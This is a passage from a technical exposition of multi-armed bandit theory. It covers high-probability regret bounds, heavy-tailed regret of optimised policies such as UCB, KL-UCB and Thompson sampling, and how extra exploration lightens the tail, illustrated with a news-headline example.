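The length of the exploration phase fixes the failure probability. With two arms, ln(1/δ)/Δ² pulls of each are enough, as before, so ζ ln T/Δ² pulls of each arm give a failure probability of at most T^(−ζ). For the news site with 10,000 visitors and ζ = 2, that means showing each headline 1,842 times, which uses more than a third of the visitors.

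Scheid and colleagues list explore-then-commit among the algorithms that satisfy their assumption, but the textbook version doesn't. Once a player has committed to arm 1, it won't react when the principal offers a payment for arm 2, so its regret grows linearly from then on. To satisfy the assumption, the player would have to keep its averages, add the current payments in each round and pull the arm with the highest total. Its regret in each round after exploration would then be at most 2r, whatever the offer.

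That still leaves windows inside the exploration phase, where the player alternates between good and bad arms and regret is proportional to t. The phase lasts on the order of T^(2/3) rounds, so the constant C in the assumption would have to grow like a power of T to cover it. A waiting time before the first window, as in the later version by Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, would fix this.

### Successive elimination

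The analysis of successive elimination uses the same good event as the analysis of UCB but bounds the regret of each round differently. On the good event, the player never drops the best arm. A suboptimal arm survives only while its gap is at most four times the bonus, whereas UCB pulls a suboptimal arm only while its gap is at most twice the bonus. Successive elimination may therefore pull the arm up to four times as often, and its worst-case regret bound is twice as large.

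Payments cause the same problem as before, since an arm the player dropped earlier may be the best one under the current offer. A small change fixes this. In each round, the player recomputes from scratch which arms survive, with payments included, and pulls the survivor with the fewest pulls so far. On the good event, the best arm always survives. The chosen arm has no more pulls than the best arm, so its bonus is at least as large, and the regret in that round is at most four times that bonus. Summing the bonuses as for UCB then gives a regret bound for every window.

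### Why EXP3 needs different loss estimates

The EXP3 algorithm works even if an adversary chooses the rewards. It is usually stated in terms of losses between 0 and 1, where the loss is 1 minus the reward. In each round the player draws arm i with probability pᵢ, proportional to exp(−η × estimated total loss of arm i), where η is a learning rate. The estimate of arm i's loss in that round is the observed loss divided by pᵢ if the player pulls arm i, and zero otherwise.

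Dividing by pᵢ makes the estimate unbiased, meaning right on average. An arm with loss 1 and probability 0.01 gets an estimate of 100 in about one round out of 100 and zero in the others. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the estimates are not independent, since the probabilities depend on earlier draws. Unbiasedness is still enough to show that EXP3's expected regret against the best fixed arm is at most √(2KT ln K), or about 6,800 for ten arms and a million rounds.

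An unbiased loss estimate isn't enough for a tail bound, because its variance is of order 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of pulling arm i, and this grows without limit as pᵢ shrinks. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that even if the algorithm sometimes pulls a uniformly random arm to keep these probabilities from getting too small, the variance of an arm's estimated total loss can still be of order T^(3/2). The standard deviation is then of order T^(3/4), much larger than the √T regret one is trying to prove.

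EXP3.P achieves a high-probability bound by combining forced exploration with a bonus for rarely pulled arms. According to *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015), algorithms of this type typically explore for at least on the order of √(KT) rounds, even when most arms are clearly bad. Many researchers thought this was unavoidable.

Neu proved that explicit exploration isn't necessary, using an estimate that Kocák, Neu, Valko and Munos introduced for a related problem. The resulting algorithm, EXP3-IX, divides the observed loss by pᵢ + γ instead of pᵢ, where γ is a small positive number. "IX" stands for implicit exploration, which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) calls "merely pretending to explore" because the player changes its loss estimates but not its sampling probabilities.

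No estimate can now exceed 1/γ, but estimates are too low on average, especially for arms with small pᵢ. This makes the player optimistic about the arms it rarely pulls, much as the bonus does in UCB.

The proof needs a limit on how far an arm's estimated total loss can rise above its true total loss. Neu shows that, for a true loss ℓ, the estimate satisfies

E[exp(2γ × estimate), given the past] ≤ 1 + 2γℓ ≤ exp(2γℓ).

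Therefore exp(2γX) has expectation at most 1, where X is an arm's accumulated overestimate. By Markov's inequality, X exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−2γε). By a union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K arms have overestimates of at most ln(K/δ)/(2γ).

The original EXP3 estimate does not satisfy the displayed inequality. With ten arms and a million rounds, Neu's choice of 2γ is about 0.00068. For an arm with loss 1 and probability 0.00001, the right-hand side is about 1.0007. The left-hand side is about 1.0001 with the new estimate but about 3 × 10²⁴ with the original one, because the original estimate is 100,000 on the rare rounds when the arm is drawn, and it appears in an exponent.

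For every δ, the regret of EXP3-IX is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The player doesn't need to know δ, so this is one algorithm with a bound at every confidence level. In the example, the bound is about 24,400 for δ = 0.05 and 97,100 for δ = 10⁻¹². Neu also gives a version for players who don't know the horizon, with a bound about 1.4 times as large.

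Neu's regret compares the player's actual losses with those of the best arm in hindsight, so it includes noise. In a stochastic bandit, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality converts this into a bound on realised regret by adding √(2T ln(1/δ)), about 7,400 for δ = 10⁻¹². A more serious limitation for a principal is that the theorem bounds regret only from the first round. Scheid and colleagues also list this algorithm as satisfying their assumption, but Neu's theorem alone doesn't bound regret over windows that start late. When a new payment changes the best arm, the player's accumulated loss estimates still favour the old one.

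### Thompson sampling

The UCB proof relies on the best arm's index never falling below that arm's true value. Thompson sampling doesn't guarantee this, because its random draw for the best arm is often below that value.

Later draws usually make up for this, but after a bad start it can take very long. Suppose rewards have variance 1, the player starts from a flat prior, and the best arm's first four rewards average 2 below its true mean. The player's belief about this arm's mean then has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the other arm is only slightly worse and the player already knows its mean well, the player picks the best arm only when that arm's draw is four standard deviations above the mean of the belief, which happens about once in 31,600 rounds. Doubling the standard deviation of the draws raises this to about once in 44 rounds.

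This is why many analyses study versions with extra variance. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) multiplies the variance by a factor σ of at least 4 and proves that, over u rounds of a long enough run, the expected number of pulls of an arm with gap Δ is at most

1 + C(σ/Δ²)(1 + ln(1 + uΔ²/σ)),

where C is a constant. This is again a statement about the average. Markov's inequality turns it into a tail bound, but only with a tail exponent below 1.

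In linear bandits, each arm is a list of d numbers and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) derives the extra variance in this setting, which has long looked like a trick to make the proof work, from a modified Bayesian update that gives less weight to the data. With a weight proportional to 1/d, the paper obtains a regret bound of order d^(3/2) √T log T.

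*Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) gives a result for the unmodified algorithm in a Gaussian model whose dimension grows in proportion to the horizon. After rescaling, the average distance between realised regret and a known limit goes to zero. Large deviations therefore become rare, but this type of convergence gives no rate, polynomial or otherwise. The result also averages over problems drawn from the prior, whereas a principal faces one particular agent.

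*High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) gives the result closest to the one for UCB. Feel-good Thompson sampling changes the algorithm's beliefs to give more weight to models in which the best available reward is high, which supplies the optimism that ordinary Thompson sampling lacks. Like Neu's proof, this one bounds the expectation of an exponential and then applies Markov's inequality, so the regret bound depends on ln(1/δ) rather than 1/δ. One term of the bound is √(32T ln(1/δ)), which is about 29,700 for a million rounds and δ = 1/T². A polynomial failure probability adds only a factor of √(ln T) to this term. The bound covers the regret of a whole run, so a principal who wants to start an experiment halfway through would still need a version for windows of rounds.

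## Why policies tuned for expected regret have heavy tails

UCB's large exploration bonus makes its failure probability tiny but adds regret in every run. Much of the bandit literature is instead about achieving the smallest possible expected regret. Policies that reach this minimum explore so little that, for many kinds of rewards, the probability of very large regret shrinks only about as fast as 1/T.

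### The least exploration a policy can get away with

Lai and Robbins's 1985 lower bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence d(a, b), which measures how easily rewards from an arm with mean a can be distinguished from those of an arm with mean b. If an arm's true mean is b, the probability that n of its rewards look as if the mean were a is roughly exp(−n d(a, b)). For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², d(a, b) = (a − b)²/(2σ²). For rewards of 0 or 1, such as clicks, d(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

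The bound covers consistent policies, meaning those whose expected number of pulls of every suboptimal arm grows more slowly than any power of T, on every problem in a given class. On average, such a policy must pull suboptimal arm i at least about

ln T / d(μᵢ, μ*)

times when T is large. For the news site with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, d(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204. A consistent policy therefore has to show the worse headline to at least about 677 of a million visitors.

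Fan and Glynn give a proof that also explains the heavy tails. Suppose a site showed the second headline only 338 times, half the minimum. Then suppose the second headline's click rate is really slightly above 0.6. Its clicks will still look like those of a headline with a rate of 0.5 with probability about exp(−0.0204 × 338), or 1 in 1,000. When that happens, the site neglects the better headline for nearly the whole run and has regret proportional to T. Since 1 in 1,000 is T^(−1/2) for a million visitors, expected regret on this second problem would grow like √T, and the policy wouldn't be consistent. With 677 showings, the probability of this mistake falls to about 1/T, which is just low enough for consistency.

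A policy is optimised if it attains the Lai–Robbins bound on every problem in its class. Examples include Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that computes its index from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, ordinary UCB with the bonus √(2 ln t / n) is also optimised, where t is the round number and n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. Its expected regret on a two-armed problem is about (2/Δ) ln T.

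The Lai–Robbins value is a limit for long horizons. In simulations of two-armed problems, *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) found that it matched UCB's expected regret only when the gap was large.

### A tail that falls like 1/x

Fan and Glynn's main theorem says that for an optimised policy and many families of reward distributions, including Gaussian rewards with a known variance,

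ln P(R(T) > x) / ln x → −1 as T → ∞,

uniformly for x between T^a and cT, for any a between 0 and 1 and a suitable constant c. In other words, the probability that realised regret exceeds x falls like 1/x on a logarithmic scale, right up to regret proportional to the horizon. They compare this to the tail of a Cauchy distribution, cut off at T because regret cannot grow any larger. We will call the power of 1/x in such a tail its decay exponent, which here is 1.

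The theorem's upper bound follows from Markov's inequality: expected regret is of order ln T, so the probability that regret exceeds x is at most of order ln T / x. The new part is a nearly matching lower bound, which shows that these policies have tails about as heavy as logarithmic expected regret allows.

### Deriving the exponent for two Gaussian arms

The derivation is for two arms with unit-variance Gaussian rewards, where arm 1's mean reward is higher by a gap Δ. It uses a change of measure, which means computing a probability in one problem from what happens in another.

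In a hypothetical problem where arm 1's mean is m below arm 2's, an optimised policy pulls arm 1 about 2 ln T / m² times and arm 2 in all other rounds. Fan and Glynn prove that this pull count is typical of individual runs, not just correct on average.

The policy sees only rewards, so it can't tell the imaginary problem from the real one if the rewards are the same. In the real problem, it will therefore neglect arm 1 in the same way whenever those few rewards look as if they came from the imaginary mean. The real mean is higher by Δ + m, so the probability of this is about

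exp(−(2 ln T / m²) × (Δ + m)²/2) = T^(−(1 + Δ/m)²).

In these runs the policy pulls arm 2 nearly all the time, and its regret is close to ΔT.

The argument works for every positive m, so we can choose m to make the probability as large as possible. A larger m requires worse rewards but fewer of them, and on balance this raises the probability. As m grows, the exponent (1 + Δ/m)² approaches 1, which proves the lower bound for regret proportional to T. For a smaller threshold x, it is enough to apply the same argument to a run of about x/Δ rounds, because realised regret never decreases.

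The order of the limits matters here. For a gap of 0.5:

| Imaginary shortfall m | Pulls of arm 1 when T = 1,000,000 | Exponent (1 + Δ/m)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110.5 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

The last row gives 0.01 pulls of an arm, which is impossible, and T would have to exceed 10^542 for the row to describe a single pull. The exponent of 1 is correct in the limit, but at realistic horizons and with a gap this large, the tail is noticeably lighter than this exponent implies.

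To check this for UCB, suppose it has pulled arm 1 only once. By round 1,000,000, that arm's bonus has risen to √(2 ln 1,000,000) ≈ 5.26. If the first reward was more than 5.76 below arm 1's mean, the index is still below arm 2's mean, and UCB has probably not tried arm 1 again. A Gaussian reward is that low with probability about 4 in a billion, so using 1/x as the probability would overstate the risk by a factor of more than 100. This factor grows with T, but more slowly than any power of T, so it becomes negligible on the logarithmic scale.

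### An unlucky start, then neglect

The derivation suggests that bad runs happen when the best arm gives poor rewards in its first few pulls. The policy then underestimates the arm and rarely collects the data that would correct the mistake. UCB's bonus eventually makes the policy pull the arm again, but it grows only like the square root of ln t.

The policy can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate arm 2 after unusually high rewards. It then keeps pulling arm 2, and the additional rewards correct the estimate. For this mistake to cause regret proportional to T, the high rewards would have to continue for a number of pulls proportional to T, and the probability of that is exponentially small in T. Neglecting arm 1 requires only about ln T low rewards, so its probability is exponentially small in ln T, which is a negative power of T.

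Fan and Glynn confirm this by showing that, given that the policy has pulled a suboptimal arm far too often, the probability that this arm's average reward is close to its true mean goes to 1. The policy's error is in its estimate of the best arm. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, among others, had described this scenario informally in earlier work.

With more than two arms, how fast the regret tail falls depends only on the best two, although all suboptimal arms contribute to expected regret. The second-best arm dominates the tail because a policy settles on the third-best arm only if it underestimates both better ones. Their rewards are independent, so the probabilities of these errors multiply. For Gaussian rewards under KL-UCB, the probability of more than x pulls of the third-best arm falls like 1/x².

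### The typical run

Most runs look nothing like this. Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, proved a central limit theorem for the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling. For two arms with unit-variance Gaussian rewards, regret is approximately normal over a long horizon, with

mean (2/Δ) ln T and standard deviation (2/Δ)√(2 ln T).

For a gap of 0.5 and T = 1,000,000, mean regret is about 55 with a standard deviation of about 21, so a typical run pulls the worse arm about 110 times, give or take 42.

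In typical runs, the spread in regret comes entirely from the rewards of the worse arm, because the policy has pulled the best arm often enough to estimate its mean almost exactly. In the disastrous runs, the spread comes instead from the best arm's early rewards.

The central limit theorem is almost no help in estimating the tail. A regret of 1,000 is 45 standard deviations above the mean, so a normal distribution would give it a probability below 10^(−400). But UCB reaches a regret of about 1,000 by round 2,000 if a single bad first reward from the best arm keeps it away from that arm until then. That reward has to be about 4.3 below its mean, which happens in roughly 8 runs out of a million.

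In Fan and Glynn's simulations, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation were very good approximations for UCB. They were less accurate for Thompson sampling at horizons of up to 50,000, although the fit improved as the horizon grew. With a gap of 0.3, a horizon of 2,000 and a million runs per setting, the distributions of pull counts were still skewed to the right for both algorithms.

### Moments above the first

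An event with a probability of about 1/T and a regret of about ΔT adds only a constant to expected regret. It adds much more to higher moments. Its contribution to the average of R(T)^p is about

(ΔT)^p × 1/T = Δ^p T^(p−1),

which grows as a power of T for every p above 1. Fan and Glynn prove that the p-th moment of an optimised policy's regret does grow at least roughly this fast when the decay exponent is 1. The second moment therefore grows roughly like T, even though the variance in the central limit theorem grows only like ln T.

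The bad runs can dominate the variance even when they are very rare. In the example with a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, the central limit theorem gives a variance of about 442. Runs in which UCB pulls the best arm once and never again have a probability of about 4.3 × 10^(−9) and a regret of about 500,000, so they add about 1,100 to the second moment. A simulation with a few thousand runs would almost certainly contain none of them, so its sample variance would be close to 442.

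### When the tail is lighter

For general reward families, the same derivation gives a decay exponent of

the smallest value of d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂) over all possible means z below μ₂,

or the value that this ratio approaches if it has no minimum. Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the best and second-best arms. The denominator determines how often the policy tries an arm that seems to have mean z, and the numerator determines how unlikely each such reward is when the true mean is μ₁. The ratio is always above 1, because μ₁ is further from z than μ₂ is.

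Fan and Glynn call a reward family discrimination equivalent if the ratio can be made arbitrarily close to 1 for every pair of means. Gaussian families with a known variance have this property because z can go to minus infinity, where the difference between μ₁ and μ₂ has little effect on the ratio. A family obtained by reweighting the uniform distribution on [0, 1] also has it, even though its rewards are bounded.

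Clicks don't have this property, because a headline can't get fewer than zero clicks. As z goes to 0, the ratio approaches ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂). For the news site, this is ln 0.4 / ln 0.5 ≈ 1.32, so the probability that regret exceeds x falls like x^(−1.32).

To calculate this number, suppose the first headline gets no clicks in its first 20 showings. KL-UCB's index for an arm with n failures and no successes is 1 − t^(−1/n) when it uses ln t as its exploration term. With 20 failures, the index is only 0.499 even at visitor 1,000,000, just below the second headline's click rate of 0.5, so KL-UCB is very unlikely to show the first headline again. The probability of 20 non-clicks in a row is 0.4^20, or about 1 in 90 million, which is close to T^(−1.32).

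Waiting times are another exception. If each reward is the negative of an exponentially distributed waiting time, the decay exponent is the ratio of the longer mean wait to the shorter, so means of one and two minutes give an exponent of 2. A single very long wait is much stronger evidence against a fast arm than against a slow one, and this holds however long the wait is.

The protection nearly disappears when the arms are similar. With click rates of 0.60 and 0.59, the exponent is only about 1.03. Fan and Glynn show that every reward family they consider includes problems with exponents arbitrarily close to 1. Someone who knows that the rewards are clicks but doesn't know the gap therefore can't assume an exponent much above 1.

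The lower bound on the tail holds for every optimised policy, but a matching upper bound requires a separate proof. Fan and Glynn proved one for KL-UCB when each reward distribution is determined by a single parameter, its mean. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, went beyond such parametric families with a generalised KL-UCB that compares an arm's whole observed distribution with every distribution in a large class, such as all distributions on an interval or all those with a bounded moment. They proved that its expected regret is optimal and that the probability of more than x pulls of the i-th best arm falls at least as fast as x^(−(i−1)), on a logarithmic scale.

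For the second-best arm, the exponent is 1, which Markov's inequality already gives when x is at least a power of T. The result adds more for smaller thresholds and for lower-ranked arms. It matches the lower bound when the class is discrimination equivalent, but Panda and Agrawal show that the two classes just mentioned are not. They leave open whether the true exponent for these classes is better than their bound. They find the exact exponent when rewards take finitely many known values, such as ratings from one to five stars.

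### An earlier result for UCB1

Policies that are not optimised can also have heavy tails. *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) reports a result of Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009) on UCB1, the anytime version of UCB with the bonus √(2 ln t / s) for an arm pulled s times by round t. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that UCB1's regret after n rounds exceeds a large enough multiple of log n is at most a negative power of log n. For most problems, this probability is also at least some negative power of log n.

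Such a probability shrinks very slowly. One version of the upper bound is proportional to 1/(log n)³. Going from a million rounds to a trillion doubles log n, so it reduces this bound only by a factor of 8.

This fits with Fan and Glynn's theorem, although the thresholds differ. If the probability that regret exceeds x falls like a power of x, it is a power of log n when x is of order log n, and a power of n when x is of order √n. UCB1's bonus is optimal for Gaussian rewards with unit variance. Rewards between 0 and 1 vary less, so UCB1 explores more than it needs to for them, but its tail is still polynomial.

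Salomon and Audibert proved that no anytime policy can do fundamentally better at this threshold if the rewards can have any distributions on [0, 1]. An anytime policy has to perform well at every round, including an early round N that is a suitable multiple of log n. By round N, it must have played mostly the arm that looks best and tried the others only about log N times, which is of order log log n. If the best arm is among those others, unlucky rewards in these few trials are enough to hide it, and the regret by round N is then already above the threshold. The probability of such rewards is exponentially small in log log n, so it is a negative power of log n.

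A policy that knows the horizon can avoid this by exploring more at the start. The impossibility result therefore applies only to policies that don't know the horizon, whereas Fan and Glynn's result applies to any policy that attains the Lai–Robbins bound.

### Misjudged variance or correlation

So far, the rewards have matched the assumptions used to design the policy. If those assumptions are slightly wrong, even expected regret can grow as a power of T.

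Suppose KL-UCB is tuned for Gaussian rewards with variance σ², but their true variance is σ₀². In the imaginary problem, the policy tries arm 1 about 2σ² ln T / m² times. The cost of each misleading reward depends on the true variance, so the probability of neglect becomes about

exp(−(2σ² ln T / m²) × (Δ + m)²/(2σ₀²)),

and for large m this approaches T^(−σ²/σ₀²). If the true variance is twice what the policy assumes, the decay exponent is 1/2. Regret proportional to T then has a probability of roughly T^(−1/2), so expected regret grows at least roughly like √T instead of ln T. If the true variance is four times as large, expected regret grows at least roughly like T^(3/4).

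This is hard to detect from typical runs. By Fan and Glynn's central limit theorem for misspecified rewards, the mean of the typical regret depends on the variance the policy assumes, not the true variance. With a gap of 0.5, a million rounds and an assumed variance of 1, typical regret is centred on 55 whether the true variance is 1 or 2. Only the standard deviation changes, from 21 to about 30. An engineer who tested the policy on a few hundred runs might see nothing alarming.

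Correlation between an arm's successive rewards has a similar effect. Fan and Glynn consider rewards in which a fraction β of each reward's deviation from the mean carries over to the arm's next reward. Even if the policy is given the exact variance of a single reward, its decay exponent is at most (1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.5 this is 1/3, and expected regret grows at least roughly like T^(2/3). A low first reward tends to be followed by more low rewards, so a run of them is much more likely than the policy is designed for.

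Mild correlation between clicks can be enough to make KL-UCB's expected regret grow faster than logarithmically. For example, the best arm might have a long-run click rate of 0.8 and the second arm a rate of 0.7. If clicks are independent, KL-UCB's decay exponent is 1.34. If the best arm's click probability is instead 0.85 after a click and 0.6 after a non-click, its long-run rate is still 0.8, but the exponent falls to 0.76 and expected regret is no longer logarithmic.

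Fan and Glynn tested these predictions by simulation. In the first experiment, KL-UCB assumed a variance of 1 and played two Gaussian arms with means 0.1 and 0, while the true variance σ₀² ranged from 1 to 4. They estimated the probability that the policy spent at least 80% of its rounds on the worse arm, then divided the logarithm of this probability by ln T. As T grew, this ratio approached −1/σ₀², as predicted. The second experiment kept the variance at 1 and varied β from 0 to 0.9. The ratio came close to −(1 − β)/(1 + β), which suggests that this limit is exact, although Fan and Glynn had proved only one direction.

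They also ran KL-UCB on clicks, with a click rate of 0.4 for the worse arm and 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525 for the better one, over horizons of 3,400 to 10,000 rounds. The curves approached the predicted exponents of 1.26, 1.36 and 1.46.

The agreement at such short horizons is impressive, but the Gaussian experiments used a gap of only 0.1. The derivation's correction to the exponent depends on Δ/m, so the limit becomes a good approximation much sooner when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.5, the exponent can still be well above 1 after a million rounds, as calculated earlier.

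### What this means for the three-parameter bound

Analyses of a second learner assume that regret over t rounds is at most C t^κ with probability at least 1 − t^(−ζ). For an optimised policy on a fixed Gaussian problem, we can now work out which values of ζ are possible. Setting x = C t^κ in Fan and Glynn's theorem, for κ between 0 and 1, gives

P(R(t) > C t^κ) ≈ t^(−κ)

on a logarithmic scale. The assumption therefore fails over long enough windows if ζ is larger than κ. This holds for windows that start in the first round, which the assumption includes. Making C larger doesn't help, because a constant factor in x has no effect on the exponent.

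In particular, an optimised policy with κ = 1/2 has a ζ of at most about 1/2, so it cannot have the ζ = 2 that Scheid and colleagues use for their UCB agent with the same κ. That agent can have ζ = 2 only because its bonus is larger. Over 10,000 rounds, lowering ζ from 2 to 1/2 raises the failure probability from one in 100 million to one in 100.

For large enough t, Markov's inequality gives any ζ below κ, so for these policies a separate tail analysis of a run from the first round would barely improve on the expectation bound.

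Converting the high-probability bound back to a bound on expected regret makes it much looser. With ζ = κ, the converted bound is C t^κ + t^(1−κ). Even with the best choice, κ = 1/2, this is of order √t, while the policy's expected regret is of order ln t. A principal who knows only the three parameters would therefore treat the policy as mediocre, even though it is one of the best on average.

The limit on ζ changes with the decay exponent. For KL-UCB on the news site, the limit is about 1.32κ, but it approaches κ as the click rates get closer together. If a Gaussian agent's rewards have twice the variance the agent was tuned for, the limit is κ/2, which is below 1/2 because κ is below 1. A principal who had assumed ζ = κ would then underestimate how often the bound fails.

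## Making the tail lighter by exploring more

An optimised policy stops pulling a seemingly bad arm after about ln T pulls, so it sometimes neglects the best arm if that arm's rewards are unluckily low over those pulls. Trying such arms more often makes this less likely, because the bad luck would have to last longer, but it adds regret in every run.

### How much exploration buys how much tail

Fan and Glynn calculate how much exploring more increases expected regret for a version of KL-UCB that divides the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 1 + b. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the bonus √(2 ln t / n) becomes roughly √(2(1 + b) ln t / n), and the policy pulls each suboptimal arm 1 + b times as often. They prove that expected regret grows by the same factor in the long run, but the probability that regret exceeds x falls like x^(−(1+b)) instead of 1/x, on a logarithmic scale.

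The change-of-measure argument gives the same rate. In the imaginary problem where arm 1's mean is m below arm 2's, the policy now pulls arm 1 about 2(1 + b) ln T / m² times. The rewards from all these pulls have to be misleading, so the original exponent is multiplied by 1 + b, even if it was already above 1. For KL-UCB on the news site, doubling the exploration raises the exponent from 1.32 to 2.64.

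For two Gaussian arms with a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, doubling the exploration raises expected regret from about 55 to 111. If the best arm has been pulled only once, its bonus at the end of the run is 7.43 instead of 5.26, so its one reward has to be at least 7.93 below its mean to keep the policy away until then. The probability of a low enough reward falls from 4 in a billion to about 1 in 10^15.

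In the three-parameter bound with x = C t^κ, the largest possible tail exponent ζ rises from κ to κ(1 + b). An anytime Gaussian agent with κ = 1/2 therefore needs about four times the optimised amount of exploration to reach ζ = 2.

The extra exploration also protects against underestimating the variance. Fan and Glynn prove that expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one. For a Gaussian policy with b = 1, the true variance can therefore be twice the assumed one. At that variance, the optimised policy's expected regret would grow at least roughly like √T. They prove a similar result for some correlated rewards.

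### Checking the rate against the union bound

The UCB agent of Scheid and colleagues uses the bonus 2√(ln(KT³)/n). Its square is (12 ln T + 4 ln K)/n, compared with 2 ln T / n for an optimised Gaussian policy. Apart from the small term in K, the agent explores six times as much, so by the exchange rate, regret proportional to T should have probability about T^(−6). The union bound proved earlier gives 2/(KT⁵), and Scheid and colleagues claim only 1/T².

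The exponents 6 and 5 come from the same calculation, but the union bound loses one power of T by summing over T possible pull counts. Fan and Glynn's proof avoids most of this loss because only pull counts of the best arm up to a few multiples of ln T matter. Beyond that, the probability that the arm still looks bad falls exponentially with further pulls. The sum therefore contributes only a factor of order ln T, which is negligible on the logarithmic scale.

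The union bound is still more useful to a principal because it holds at every horizon, for all arm means and for every window, whereas the exchange rate is an asymptotic limit for one fixed problem.

Knowing the horizon helps this agent too. Its bonus is at full size from the first round, so the probability that its regret exceeds even a threshold of order √T is about T^(−6). An anytime policy with six times the optimised exploration would reduce that probability only to about T^(−3).

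### UCB-V and UCB-Horizon

UCB-V, a policy by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, estimates each arm's variance from its rewards. Its bonus is

√(2θV ln t / n) + 3θ ln t / n,

where V is the observed variance and θ sets the amount of exploration. Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, writes this parameter as ζ, which here already stands for the tail exponent.

For θ above 1, expected regret is logarithmic, and its bound is much smaller than UCB1's when the rewards vary little. For θ below 1, expected regret can grow like a power of T on some problems. The probability that regret exceeds a suitable multiple of ln T is at most (C′/ln T)^(θ/2), so increasing θ makes the tail lighter, but it also increases the bound on expected regret. This probability does fall slowly with T whenever the best arm can give a reward below the second-best arm's mean, because a few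 such rewards at the start can make it look worse than the second-best arm.

Audibert illustrates this with an arm that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and another that always pays 0.495. With θ = 1 and a horizon of 16,384, the distribution of regret has two peaks, a sharp one from ordinary runs and a broad one from runs in which the better arm started badly. But the arms' means differ by only 0.005, and the better arm's average reward still has a standard deviation of 0.004 after 16,384 pulls. Some of the bad runs must therefore happen because the arms are hard to tell apart, not just because of the first few rewards.

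UCB-Horizon sets θ = 3 and replaces ln t with ln T. In round 100 of a million, this triples the logarithm, from 4.6 to 13.8, so the policy does much more of its exploring early. Its expected regret bound is similar to that of UCB-V with the same θ, but the probability that its regret exceeds a multiple of ln T is at most C′/T.

Salomon and Audibert state that a simpler known-horizon policy, with the bonus √(2 ln T / n), can reach a failure probability below any chosen power of T if the multiple of ln T is large enough. This can't be right for high powers. On the news site, if the first headline gets no clicks in its first 8 ln T showings, its index is at most 0.5 for the rest of the run, and the site will almost certainly ignore it. The probability of getting no clicks in those showings is 0.4^(8 ln T), or about T^(−7.3). The size of the bonus therefore limits the exponent, as it does the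 exchange rate.

### Why not knowing the horizon hurts

Audibert conjectured that no anytime policy could match UCB-Horizon's tail. Salomon and Audibert confirmed this a year later with an impossibility theorem, and the obstacle appears even in a small example they give.

Arm 2 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and otherwise gives 0. The player knows all of this except which of the two probabilities is correct.

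Suppose first that arm 1's reward probability is 1/4, so arm 1 is worse. To keep its regret logarithmic at every round, the policy can pull arm 1 only about C ln N times by round N. Now suppose the probability is 3/4. Each possible reward from arm 1 is still at least a third as likely as before, so with probability at least about (1/3)^(C ln N), or N^(−1.1C), the policy still pulls arm 1 only about C ln N times by round N. Take N = 4C ln T. In these runs, the policy pulls arm 2, now the worse arm, nearly 4C ln T times by round N, so its regret is of order ln T with a larger constant than allowed. The probability of this is at least about a negative power of ln T, which is far larger than 1/T.

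With C = 1 and T = 1,000,000, N is about 55 and arm 1 has had about four pulls. The estimate is then (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, while the target was 1 in 1,000,000.

The proof requires two possible problems in which an arm has the same reward distribution but is best in only one problem. It must also be impossible to tell with certainty from the other arms' rewards which problem the learner faces. Some restricted sets of problems contain no such pair. This can be true of a finite list of problems, and it is true of click problems in which an arm's possible click rates when it is best differ by at least a fixed amount from its possible rates when it is not.

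The most practical exception is when the player knows the best mean but not which arm has it. For this case, Salomon and Audibert's policy GCL* gives each arm a score of n × (best mean − average)², or zero if the average is above the best mean, and pulls the arm with the lowest score. Suppose the news site knows that the better headline has a click rate of 0.6. If the first headline gets no clicks in 20 showings, its score is 20 × 0.36 = 7.2. The second headline, with an average near 0.5, reaches that score after about 720 showings, and the site then returns to the first. After the same start, KL-UCB would probably not show the first headline again for a million visitors.

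In simulations with 100,000 runs per setting, knowing the horizon brought a small but consistent gain. GCL* had lower expected regret than both versions of UCB in all settings but one, even when the UCB versions used their best exploration parameter.

### Tails that fall exponentially

All the tails so far decay polynomially at best. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, call a policy light-tailed if, for every c > 0, the probability of regret above cT is at most about exp(−C T^γ) for some positive C and γ, even on the worst problem for that horizon. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "light-tailed" in probability theory, which would exclude γ < 1, but it rules out every polynomial tail.

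A consistent policy can't be light-tailed. On any fixed problem, for every positive γ, it pulls a bad arm fewer than T^γ times if T is large enough. So if that arm were actually the best, fewer than T^γ misleading rewards would make the policy neglect it, and the probability of getting those rewards can't be as small as exp(−C T^γ).

If one gives up consistency, a small change to UCB or successive elimination is enough. Simchi-Levi and colleagues replace the usual bonus, σ√(η ln T / n), with

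σ√(ηT ln T) / n,

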